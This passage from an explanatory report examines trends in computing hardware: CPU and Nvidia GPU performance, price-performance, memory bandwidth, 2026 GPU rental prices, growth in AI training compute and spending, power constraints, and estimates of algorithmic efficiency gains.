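| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | under 2% |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | under 2% |

The doubling times in the table follow from the growth rates. The textbook's own doubling times, two years for 1986–2003 and eight years for 2011–2015, do not match its growth rates.

From 1986 to 2003, processor performance grew 52 percent a year, mostly because clock rates rose 40 percent a year. Work done per clock cycle grew about 9 percent a year. Hennessy and Patterson attribute the slowdown in 2003 to limits on power and to a shortage of instructions that a processor can run at the same time. They attribute the slower growth in later periods to Amdahl's law and the end of Moore's law. The growth rate for the last period is based on only a few years of data.

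Software complicates these measurements. Compilers are the programs that translate code for the processor, and since about 2007 the best scores have come from compilers that automatically spread a task over several cores. Danowitz and colleagues found that one benchmark's score rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) adjusts for this effect and still finds that growth in floating-point performance fell sharply, from 64 percent a year before 2004 to 21 percent afterwards, which lengthened the doubling time from 1.4 to 3.6 years.

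The gap between single and multiple tasks also appears in costs. Coyle and Hampton estimate that from 2000 to 2022, the cost of computing on processors fell almost 1,000-fold for many tasks run at once and a little over tenfold for single tasks. In Nordhaus's series, the cost fell about 10,000-fold from 1990 to 2010.

The rate of improvement for computing as a whole also depends on what share of the work has moved to GPUs, which run thousands of operations in parallel. Nobody had good data on this share, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. The cost of computing halved every 16 years after 2015 if GPUs did 5 percent of the work by 2022, and every 3.6 years if they did half of it.

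### Computing per unit of energy

Gains in energy efficiency slowed for the same reason as gains in clock speed. The energy of one switch is proportional to C·V², so it falls by a factor of k³, or 2.9, in each generation under Dennard scaling, but only by a factor of k if the voltage stays fixed. With two-year generations, the number of switches per unit of energy doubles every 16 months under Dennard scaling and about every four years at fixed voltage.

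Koomey's revised doubling time of 2.6 years, for whole computers after 2000, lies between these extremes. The original figure, for the preceding half century, was 1.5 years. Doubling every 1.5 years gives a gain of about 100-fold over a decade, while doubling every 2.6 years gives about 14-fold. The later rate is faster than a fixed voltage would allow, probably because the voltage still fell a little and designers learned to switch off idle parts of the chip. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that such techniques had cut power eightfold by 2012, but that the savings had stopped growing.

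In October 2026, MIT Technology Review wrote that growth in computation per unit of energy was starting to slow, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary. Energy efficiency matters more now than it did when computers were smaller, because available electricity limits how much computing a data centre can do.

### Transistor counts up to 2025

Transistor counts kept growing rapidly for longer than clock speeds did. Danowitz and colleagues found that in the 25 years after the 80386, the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold, halving about every 2.1 years, while the number per processor grew 16,000-fold, doubling about every 1.8 years. Larger chips and tighter layouts accounted for the difference. After 2005, however, layouts became looser again by a factor of about two, relative to the smallest features that manufacturers could make.

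*What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) reports that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The evidence is a chart that compares the average number of transistors per processor in each year from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years. The data come from a new database that Koomey and Zachary Schmidt began about five years earlier and later merged with work by Neil Thompson's group at MIT. It covers GPUs as well as ordinary processors. MIT released it on 17 November 2026 at a supercomputing conference in Las Vegas (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

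The chart shows the geometric mean for each year's processors, so a growing share of small, low-power chips could also lower the line even if the largest chips kept pace. But larger chips hold more transistors, so a shortfall in transistor count may understate the slowdown in density.

### The dispute over processor prices

Some economists think official statistics exaggerated the slowdown. The US producer price index for chips tracks each model's price from month to month. This works if manufacturers cut the price of old models when better ones appear, but David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argue that Intel largely stopped cutting its list prices during the 2000s. If a 300-dollar processor keeps its price until a 300-dollar successor with twice the performance replaces it, the index shows no change, although the price of performance has halved. The three economists conclude that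 quality-adjusted prices were still falling quickly when the official index had almost levelled off.

Later work by Byrne and other colleagues, which Coyle and Hampton summarize, supports this view with an index based on the number of transistors sold. The index shows a smaller boom in the 1990s and a smaller slowdown from the late 2000s than official figures do.

Coyle and Hampton used release prices, so unchanged list prices for old models do not affect their results. Their doubling times imply that cost fell by 36 percent a year in 2000–2005 and 19 percent a year in 2005–2015. The official index they use, which covers a broad group of chips and parts, fell by only 6 and 5 percent a year in those periods. From 2015 to 2022, both the cost and the index fell by about 3 percent a year. The official figures therefore missed much of the improvement, but the slowdown still appears with better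 measurement. The dispute also does not affect clock speeds, benchmark times or transistor counts, which do not involve prices.

### What each doubling costs

Keeping Moore's law going has required more and more research. In 2020, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They measured research effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Their data cover about 43 years, or 21 to 22 doublings at Moore's pace, so each doubling took on average about 14 percent more research effort than the one before.

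Factories have become more expensive too. Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, observed that the price of a chip factory doubles about every four years. In 2022, Intel announced that two new factories in Ohio would cost more than 20 billion dollars. If a factory's output of transistors doubles every two years while its price doubles every four, the factory cost per transistor still halves every four years. But if output also takes four years to double, the cost per transistor stops falling.

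Few companies can afford such factories. According to Hennessy and Patterson, 19 companies could make the most advanced logic chips in the early 2000s, but only four could by 2015, when the industry published its last joint technology forecast. A company can recover the cost only by selling very many chips, so progress increasingly depends on market growth.

### Consequences for self-reinforcing progress

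These figures make it possible to test Kurzweil's idea that better computers speed up the invention of still better ones. Let A be the density of chips and R the research effort. A simple model is

dA/dt = θ·R·A^(1−β)

where θ is a constant and β measures how much harder progress becomes as density rises. Steady exponential growth requires R to grow in proportion to A^β. Since R rose 18-fold while A rose about 3 million-fold, β is about 0.19.

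With a constant number of researchers, A would grow at a rate proportional to A^0.81, which is slower than exponential. If the first doubling took two years, the tenth would take almost seven, and all ten would take about 39 years instead of 20. The growth of the chip industry prevented this slowdown. Better chips brought in more revenue, which paid for more researchers and larger factories. This feedback depends on sales, so it weakens if each new generation offers buyers less extra performance for the money.

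Computers could also add to the research effort directly. If R rose in proportion to computing power, the exponent in the model would be 1.81, and growth would be much faster than exponential. But this calculation counts computers' contribution to research only in the future. Chip designers have used ever better computers since the 1970s, and they still needed 18 times as many people to keep the pace steady. If R had included the computers' contribution over that period, it would have risen by more than 18-fold, and β would be larger than 0.19.

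AI that does the designers' own work could strengthen the feedback beyond what earlier software achieved. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, describes a processor called Frostbite. In tests before manufacture, it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor that runs its instructions in order, and 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning. The larger gain equals a little over two doublings, or nearly six years of progress at the 2.6-year pace that Koomey found after 2000. However, many existing chips already use more advanced designs than the processor used for comparison. Faster design also does not fix leakage or shorten the years it takes to build a factory.

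## How fast are AI chips improving?

The GPUs that run most AI systems have doubled in speed about every year and a half since 2007, while improvement in ordinary processors has slowed. GPU prices also rose, so most estimates of the doubling time for speed per dollar fall between 1.7 and 2.5 years. Memory has improved more slowly. Much of the gain in speed came from changes that manufacturers can make only once or a few times, such as calculating with shorter numbers. In 2026 the rent for existing chips went up, so customers paid more for the same computing.

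### Speed, memory and power since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025. Nvidia has more than 90 percent of this market. The paper fits exponential trends to the chips' theoretical peak speeds, because no single benchmark covers them all.

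The speed of a GPU depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit precision, while AI models usually work well with 16 bits or fewer. Memory bandwidth, also shown in the table, is the amount of data that a chip can exchange with its memory each second.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
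| 64-bit speed | 20.1% to 40.1% | 3.79 to 2.05 years |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 years |

Nvidia had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit trend uses 32-bit speeds for the earlier chips. The switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers therefore accounts for about one of the 12 or 13 doublings in that trend.

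The 64-bit figures vary because some chips have many 64-bit units and others very few. Among Nvidia's fastest chips, 64-bit speed peaked in 2022 and then fell, as the company used the space for AI arithmetic instead. AMD chose differently, and in 2025 its best chip was only 12 percent faster than Nvidia's at 16 bits but 63 times as fast at 64 bits.

The 16-bit speed of each year's fastest chip doubled every 1.32 years, faster than across the whole range of chips and almost as fast as Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. The fastest chip's power rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, but its 16-bit speed per watt still doubled every 1.57 years. Koomey found a doubling time of 2.6 years for whole computers after 2000. Part of this difference also comes from the switch to shorter numbers.

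### Which gains can be repeated?

Halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles the speed, because the circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and more of them fit on a chip. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. But they reduce accuracy, and programmers need special methods to convert a model to very short numbers without spoiling its results. This source of progress is running out. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and going from 4 bits to 1 would allow just two more halvings.

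A second gain came from units built to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. AI models spend most of their time on this calculation. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, which multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in a single cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Each number in the two multiplied matrices is used in four of the products, so the chip spends less effort fetching data and instructions.

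Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit hardware and the first Tensor Cores together made 16-bit calculations roughly ten times faster. Nvidia has since built larger Tensor Cores, but it can't repeat the gain from introducing them. Since 2020, Tensor Cores have also been able to skip zeros, which doubles their peak speed if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Many programs can't use this feature.

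Chips also became faster by getting bigger. Nvidia's dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, grew almost to the largest size that the manufacturing equipment can print. With the Blackwell generation in 2024, the company began joining two dies into one GPU. The study counts the pair as a single chip, so speed per chip doubles even if neither die is faster. Manufacturers can add more dies, but each one needs more silicon and power, so speed per dollar improves much less.

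Shrinking transistors is the most repeatable way to improve chips, although each new generation takes more research and a more expensive factory. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at the measured rates, because using numbers with fewer bits and multiple dies are short-term solutions that may soon have diminishing returns.

### Huang's law

The best-known claim about GPU progress is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The original version was a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.08 years. A version that Nvidia presented in 2024 is faster, at 1,000-fold in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

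The 2024 version compares different kinds of arithmetic. It starts with the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and ends with the B200 of 2024, which performs 20,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers while skipping zeros. A rough breakdown of the increase looks like this:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4 |
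| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | 2 |
| First Tensor Cores | about 5 |
| Everything else | about 13 |
| Total | about 1,050 |

The factor of five for Tensor Cores is what remains of the tenfold gain after dividing by an assumed factor of two for 16-bit hardware, which the P100 already had. "Everything else" includes smaller transistors, larger dies, later Tensor Cores and higher power. On its own, a 13-fold gain in eight years is a doubling about every 2.2 years.

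Shorter numbers benefit anyone whose model works equally well with 4 bits. But extending Huang's law for another eight years means assuming another fourfold cut, from 4 bits to 1, which is the shortest a number can be.

### What a dollar buys

When speed and price both grow exponentially, the number of doublings per year for speed per dollar is the difference between the two rates:

1/T(speed per dollar) = 1/T(speed) − 1/T(price)

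Here T is the doubling time. For 32-bit speed, 1/1.67 − 1/5.03 = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 doublings a year, or one every 2.5 years. The same calculation for 16-bit speed gives one doubling every 2.0 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimated speed per dollar directly and found that it grew 31.3 percent a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 40.8 percent for 16-bit. These rates imply almost the same doubling times. However, the researchers had to leave out about a third of the GPUs because they had no prices for them. Nvidia seldom publishes prices for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own.

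The prices are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting for inflation of about 2.5 percent a year, roughly the US average over the period, would give doubling times for speed per dollar of about 2.3 years at 32-bit and 1.9 years at 16-bit. Speed per dollar improved slightly more slowly for the fastest chip of each year than for the whole range, because the price of the fastest chip rose by 22.7 percent a year.

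Other studies reach different results mainly because they cover different chips. Epoch AI found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPU models from 2006 to 2021, counting each model once regardless of how many units it sold. For the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 3.1 years. Epoch AI suspected that this faster rate partly reflected laboratories buying better GPUs than before, and considered a doubling time below two years implausible.

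Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss a slower estimate by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that each year GPU speed rose 23 percent and prices fell 1 percent. This implies that speed per dollar doubled every 3.2 years. Their data include laptop and gaming chips and exclude Tensor Cores.

Epoch AI's newer estimate, for the average dollar spent on AI chips, gives more weight to chips that sell well.

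| Study | What it counts | Period | Doubling time of speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues | 32-bit speed, all kinds of GPU | not given here | 3.2 years |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 32-bit speed, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit speed, Nvidia datacentre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit speed, Nvidia datacentre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years |
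| Epoch AI, newer estimate | speed times bits, average dollar spent | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

Epoch AI's estimated doubling time of 1.7 years has a 90 percent interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Most of the growth came from one change of generation, as Blackwell chips went from nothing to almost four fifths of spending, so these twelve quarters are weak evidence of the long-run pace. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise in performance per dollar over 2.75 years, or a doubling every 2.1 years.

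A longer comparison seems to support the faster figure. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, doubling every 1.7 years.

This result depends on how one compares number formats. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip normally gets the same score at 4 bits as at 8. The newest chips score higher at 4 bits. The B300, from the same generation as the GB300, performs 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, which makes its 4-bit score 56 percent higher. The 200-fold gain over the P100 matches the 4-bit score. With the 8-bit score, performance per dollar would have doubled about every two years since 2016, and Epoch AI's average for the last quarter of 2025 would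 be nearly a fifth lower. For buyers who can't use 4-bit arithmetic, about two years is therefore a better estimate of the doubling time.

### Why memory holds chips back

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies the numbers. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the ratio of 16-bit calculation speed to memory bandwidth grew 32.5 percent a year. Therefore, the number of operations a program must perform on each byte to keep the chip busy doubled about every two and a half years. Programs that perform fewer operations per byte leave part of the chip idle.

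A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it must read its parameters from memory for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long this takes for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through the parameters takes 0.868 milliseconds, and generating 1,000 tokens takes at least 868 milliseconds.

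The rack can serve many conversations with the same pass, which spreads this cost. Each conversation adds about half a millisecond for reading the model's stored record of its earlier text. Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The model can process the input tokens in parallel, so that stage depends mostly on arithmetic. In total, each conversation needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. Arithmetic and memory access can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the time for B conversations:

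time in milliseconds = max(1.5·B, 869 + 0.5·B)

With 200 conversations, the arithmetic takes 300 milliseconds and memory access takes 969 milliseconds. Doubling the memory bandwidth would halve the total time, but doubling the speed of arithmetic would not reduce it. Arithmetic takes longer than memory access only above about 870 conversations.

Real systems reach neither peak arithmetic speed nor peak memory bandwidth. When Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 test runs of a closely related AI model, the chips achieved about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also includes time that chips spend exchanging data with each other. These losses make memory a bottleneck more often than you would expect from the chips' specifications.

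A rack of GB300 chips does 50 percent more 4-bit operations per second than a rack of GB200 chips but has the same memory bandwidth, so the faster arithmetic does not speed up work that is limited by bandwidth. The GB300 rack also has about 54 percent more memory, which leaves room for more or longer conversations.

Memory bandwidth also had a one-off jump in 2016, when Nvidia introduced HBM, the stacked memory for AI processors, in its datacentre GPUs and the best bandwidth more than doubled. Since then the bandwidth of chips with HBM has grown 26.8 percent a year, doubling every 2.9 years. Shorter numbers also ease the bottleneck, because the same bandwidth carries more of them, but that gain has the limit already described.

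Chipmakers have recently put more emphasis on memory. The H200, for example, has 76 percent more memory than the otherwise similar H100, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for the computing power used in its text-generation estimates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also shows that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These totals depend on how many chips companies buy, but the difference between them suggests that arithmetic speed alone understates recent progress for such work.

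### Rents and memory prices in 2026

A chip's price can change without any change in technology. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, its performance per dollar therefore rose by about a quarter, although the chip was no faster.

In 2026 rents moved the other way. Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, raised its prices for the second time in three months, Reuters reported in KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. Its rival CoreWeave was also signing contracts at higher prices. The Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, in *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, listed the new hourly rates for customers without a long-term contract:

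| Chip | Old rate | Rate from 1 October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

These rates help separate changes in the price of computing from technical progress. Measured as speed multiplied by bits, the B300 has 3.54 times the performance of the H200. A dollar therefore rented 2.03 times as much computing on a B300 as on an H200 before the price increase, and 2.01 times as much afterwards. The increase reduced the amount of computing a dollar rented on either chip by about a sixth. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 49 percent a year, a 20 percent price increase cancels five to six months of progress.

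Rents for older chips also rose, although they normally fall as newer generations arrive. Using figures from Ornn, a company that publishes price indexes for computing, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22 percent in a month, and linked the rise to a shortage of newer chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the rent of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, rose 20 percent from March to September 2026. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 percent, even though more were listed.

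Older chips can still compete on some tasks. Ornn calculates that, at 1 September rental prices, a fully used A100 generated a million tokens with the open model gpt-oss-120b for 12 cents, compared with 15 cents on a B200 and 27 cents on an H100. The A100 and H100 figures come from different test setups, so the gap between them is uncertain.

Rental prices also depend on how they are measured. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index of completed rentals had risen 4.6 percent in a month, a much smaller increase than Nebius's.

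Memory became more expensive at the same time. Nebius raised its hourly charge for server memory by about 41 percent, from 0.32 to 0.45 cents per gigabyte. This charge is for ordinary memory in servers with AMD processors, so it does not show how much HBM prices changed. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the shortage of memory chips to demand from AI data centres, and expect it to widen the gap between computing speed and memory.

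## Why does AI computing grow faster than chips improve?

AI computing grows faster than chips improve mainly because companies spend more on it every year. The computing used to train a leading language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and larger budgets account for nearly four fifths of that growth. At this pace, in about five and a half years a single training run would cost as much as the whole industry now invests in a year. Better algorithms and data also reduce the computing a model needs, but estimates of this gain range from less than twofold to more than tenfold a year.

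### How much of the growth is bought

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models was growing by a factor of 5 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the rest of the growth comes from cheaper computing:

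growth in training compute = growth in cost × growth in computing per dollar

5 = 3.5 × 1.43

This growth equals 2.3 doublings a year, of which spending supplies 1.8 and cheaper computing 0.5. With a constant budget, training compute would double about every 23 months instead of every 5.2. The factor of 1.43 for cheaper computing is close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI measures for the price-performance of AI chips, although the two figures cover different years. The 1.43 is also imprecise, because it would be 1.14 if training compute grew 4 times a year and 1.71 if it grew 6 times. Spending would still account for at least 70 percent of the growth at either rate.

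The split between spending and chip improvement is more even for the industry as a whole. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Dividing 2.5 by the 1.49-fold annual gain in computing power per dollar shows that spending grew about 68 percent a year, which accounts for 57 percent of the doublings. Epoch AI sees statistically insignificant signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

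Kurzweil's 2005 model includes a term, N, for the growing resources spent on computation. Training compute corresponds to N multiplied by price-performance, and most of its growth has come from N. A chart of training compute is therefore poor evidence that the technology itself doubles every five months.

### How one company can outgrow the industry

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, because installation takes time. The world total had tripled in a year. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

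OpenAI and its rival Anthropic could increase their computing faster than the world total grew because together they used only 15 to 20 percent of it, but they can't do so indefinitely. If they start with a 20 percent share and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling with chips that improve by 49 percent a year, the industry would have to raise its investment about 2.7-fold every year, compared with the recent 1.7-fold.

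### How long spending can keep rising

Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run, but rental prices allow a rough estimate. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At a third of that speed and October's average rent of $2.74 an hour, a run the size of Grok 4 would cost about $1.1 billion. Starting from $1 billion, the number of years before the cost reaches a ceiling is

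years = ln(ceiling / $1 billion) / ln 3.5

| Ceiling for one training run | Amount | Years of 3.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026 | $50 billion | 3.1 |
| A year of AI investment worldwide, at the 2026 pace | about $1 trillion | 5.5 |
| A year of world economic output | over $100 trillion | about 9 |

The answer does not depend much on the starting cost. If some unpublished run has already cost $3.5 billion, spending would reach each ceiling one year sooner. Realistic limits are also tighter than those in the table, because a company needs most of its computing to serve customers and try out ideas.

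Even if AI investment kept growing by 70 percent a year, the cost of one run would equal the industry's annual investment after nine and a half years instead of five and a half. That investment would then be about $160 trillion a year, more than the world economy now produces.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if computing grows fivefold a year until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times more of it. If the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year for five years, it would rise from $1 billion to $525 billion.

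### Money, power and construction in late 2026

Spending had not slowed much by the autumn of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The cloud companies that build most of the data centres were under more financial strain. As of June, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

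Sources disagree on whether money already limits the growth of AI computing. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck and estimates that nearly $7 trillion of investment will be needed by 2030, based on a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $38 billion per gigawatt. Its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue.

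But Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guaranteed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that lenders committed for them. Most of the guaranteed debt paid 5.75 percent interest, while lenders without the guarantee asked for 8.5 percent, partly because they were lower in the order of repayment. The deal shows that AI companies can borrow far beyond their income for a year or two, but suppliers can't keep guaranteeing debts that triple every year.

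Power is a second constraint. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found that computing capacity per site has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had the most power capacity in November, with about 1.04 gigawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The city of San Diego uses 0.8 gigawatts on average.

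The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3.6 gigawatts by then. Current plans imply a slowdown to one doubling about every 16 months. The shortfall is a factor of 1.6, which is larger than the error in most of Epoch AI's power estimates, since about 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Developers can partly get around the limit on power at one site by splitting a training run across several.

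Epoch AI estimates that a new site takes 2.1 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. The estimate is approximate because it relies on satellite images, permits and company statements. At fivefold yearly growth, training compute rises about 29-fold in that time, so companies have to commit to buildings long before they know whether they can afford to fill them.

### Algorithmic efficiency as a second multiplier

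A training method that reaches the same result with a third of the computing is equivalent to tripling the number of chips. Researchers call this factor (here, three) the compute-equivalent gain and multiply it by the actual training compute to get "effective compute".

Researchers usually estimate the gain by collecting data on many models and measuring how much less computing later ones needed for the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Researchers quoted this figure widely, along with a total gain of 22,000-fold.

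The statistical model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Laboratories with more computing may also have better methods, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that this could seriously distort the estimate, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho still puts current progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold, partly because the older figure leaves out improvements made after the main stage of training.

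New algorithms alone can't easily explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet Ho notes that their designs are not very different.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency. Together, the improvements made the network 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

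The advantage of the Transformer grew with scale. To reach an easy accuracy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of leading models in 2023 and got the following breakdown:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Transformers instead of LSTMs | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
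| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The total equals a 2.1-fold gain per year. The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total when measured logarithmically. For small models, the researchers estimate a gain of only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than Moore's law provided in ten years. The larger figure is uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which it applies.

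If an algorithm's gain over an older one grows with scale, buying more chips can look like algorithmic progress. Suppose the gain over an LSTM is (C/C₀)ᵃ, where C is training compute and C₀ and a are constants. If C grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, the measured gain grows by a factor of 4.1ᵃ a year even without new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate growth of 63 percent a year for a series of increasingly large Transformers with the same design, which implies that a is about 0.35. Compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so their measured progress is zero.

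*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. In the usual model, capability is T times A, so it can rise without limit on a fixed number of chips as algorithms improve. In the alternative model, better algorithms help only while A is below T. With T fixed, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

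Some progress requires no increase in scale. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyses a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Together with earlier results for comparable models, the contest records imply a gain of 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, only slightly faster than the price-performance of AI chips improves. Some of the winning techniques may not work on larger models, and contestants cannot change the data.

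### Better data and catching up

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues from experience that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In one test of this idea, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model's score on one benchmark using fewer than 30 billion tokens of carefully filtered text, while the original may have used 100 billion. Gundlach credits part of the saving to better use of data, since OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times. Including all such gains raises the estimate from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold a year.

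Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, using 3 percent of the computing. But somebody had to train BERT first, so with distillation, catching up with the best model takes much less computing than surpassing it.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a capability index, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that level so far. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Results for single levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, so the average depends heavily on a few models. A critic also pointed out that later models are more likely to have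 been trained specifically for the benchmarks.

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Training compute for equal performance, across published models | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Experiments extended to the scale of leading models | 2.1-fold |
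| Gundlach, 2019–2026 | Small models of fixed size, same data | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach, 2019–2026 | The same, with better data | 2.2-fold |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, 2023–2025 | Catching up with earlier leading models | 16- to 60-fold |
| Ho, in Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

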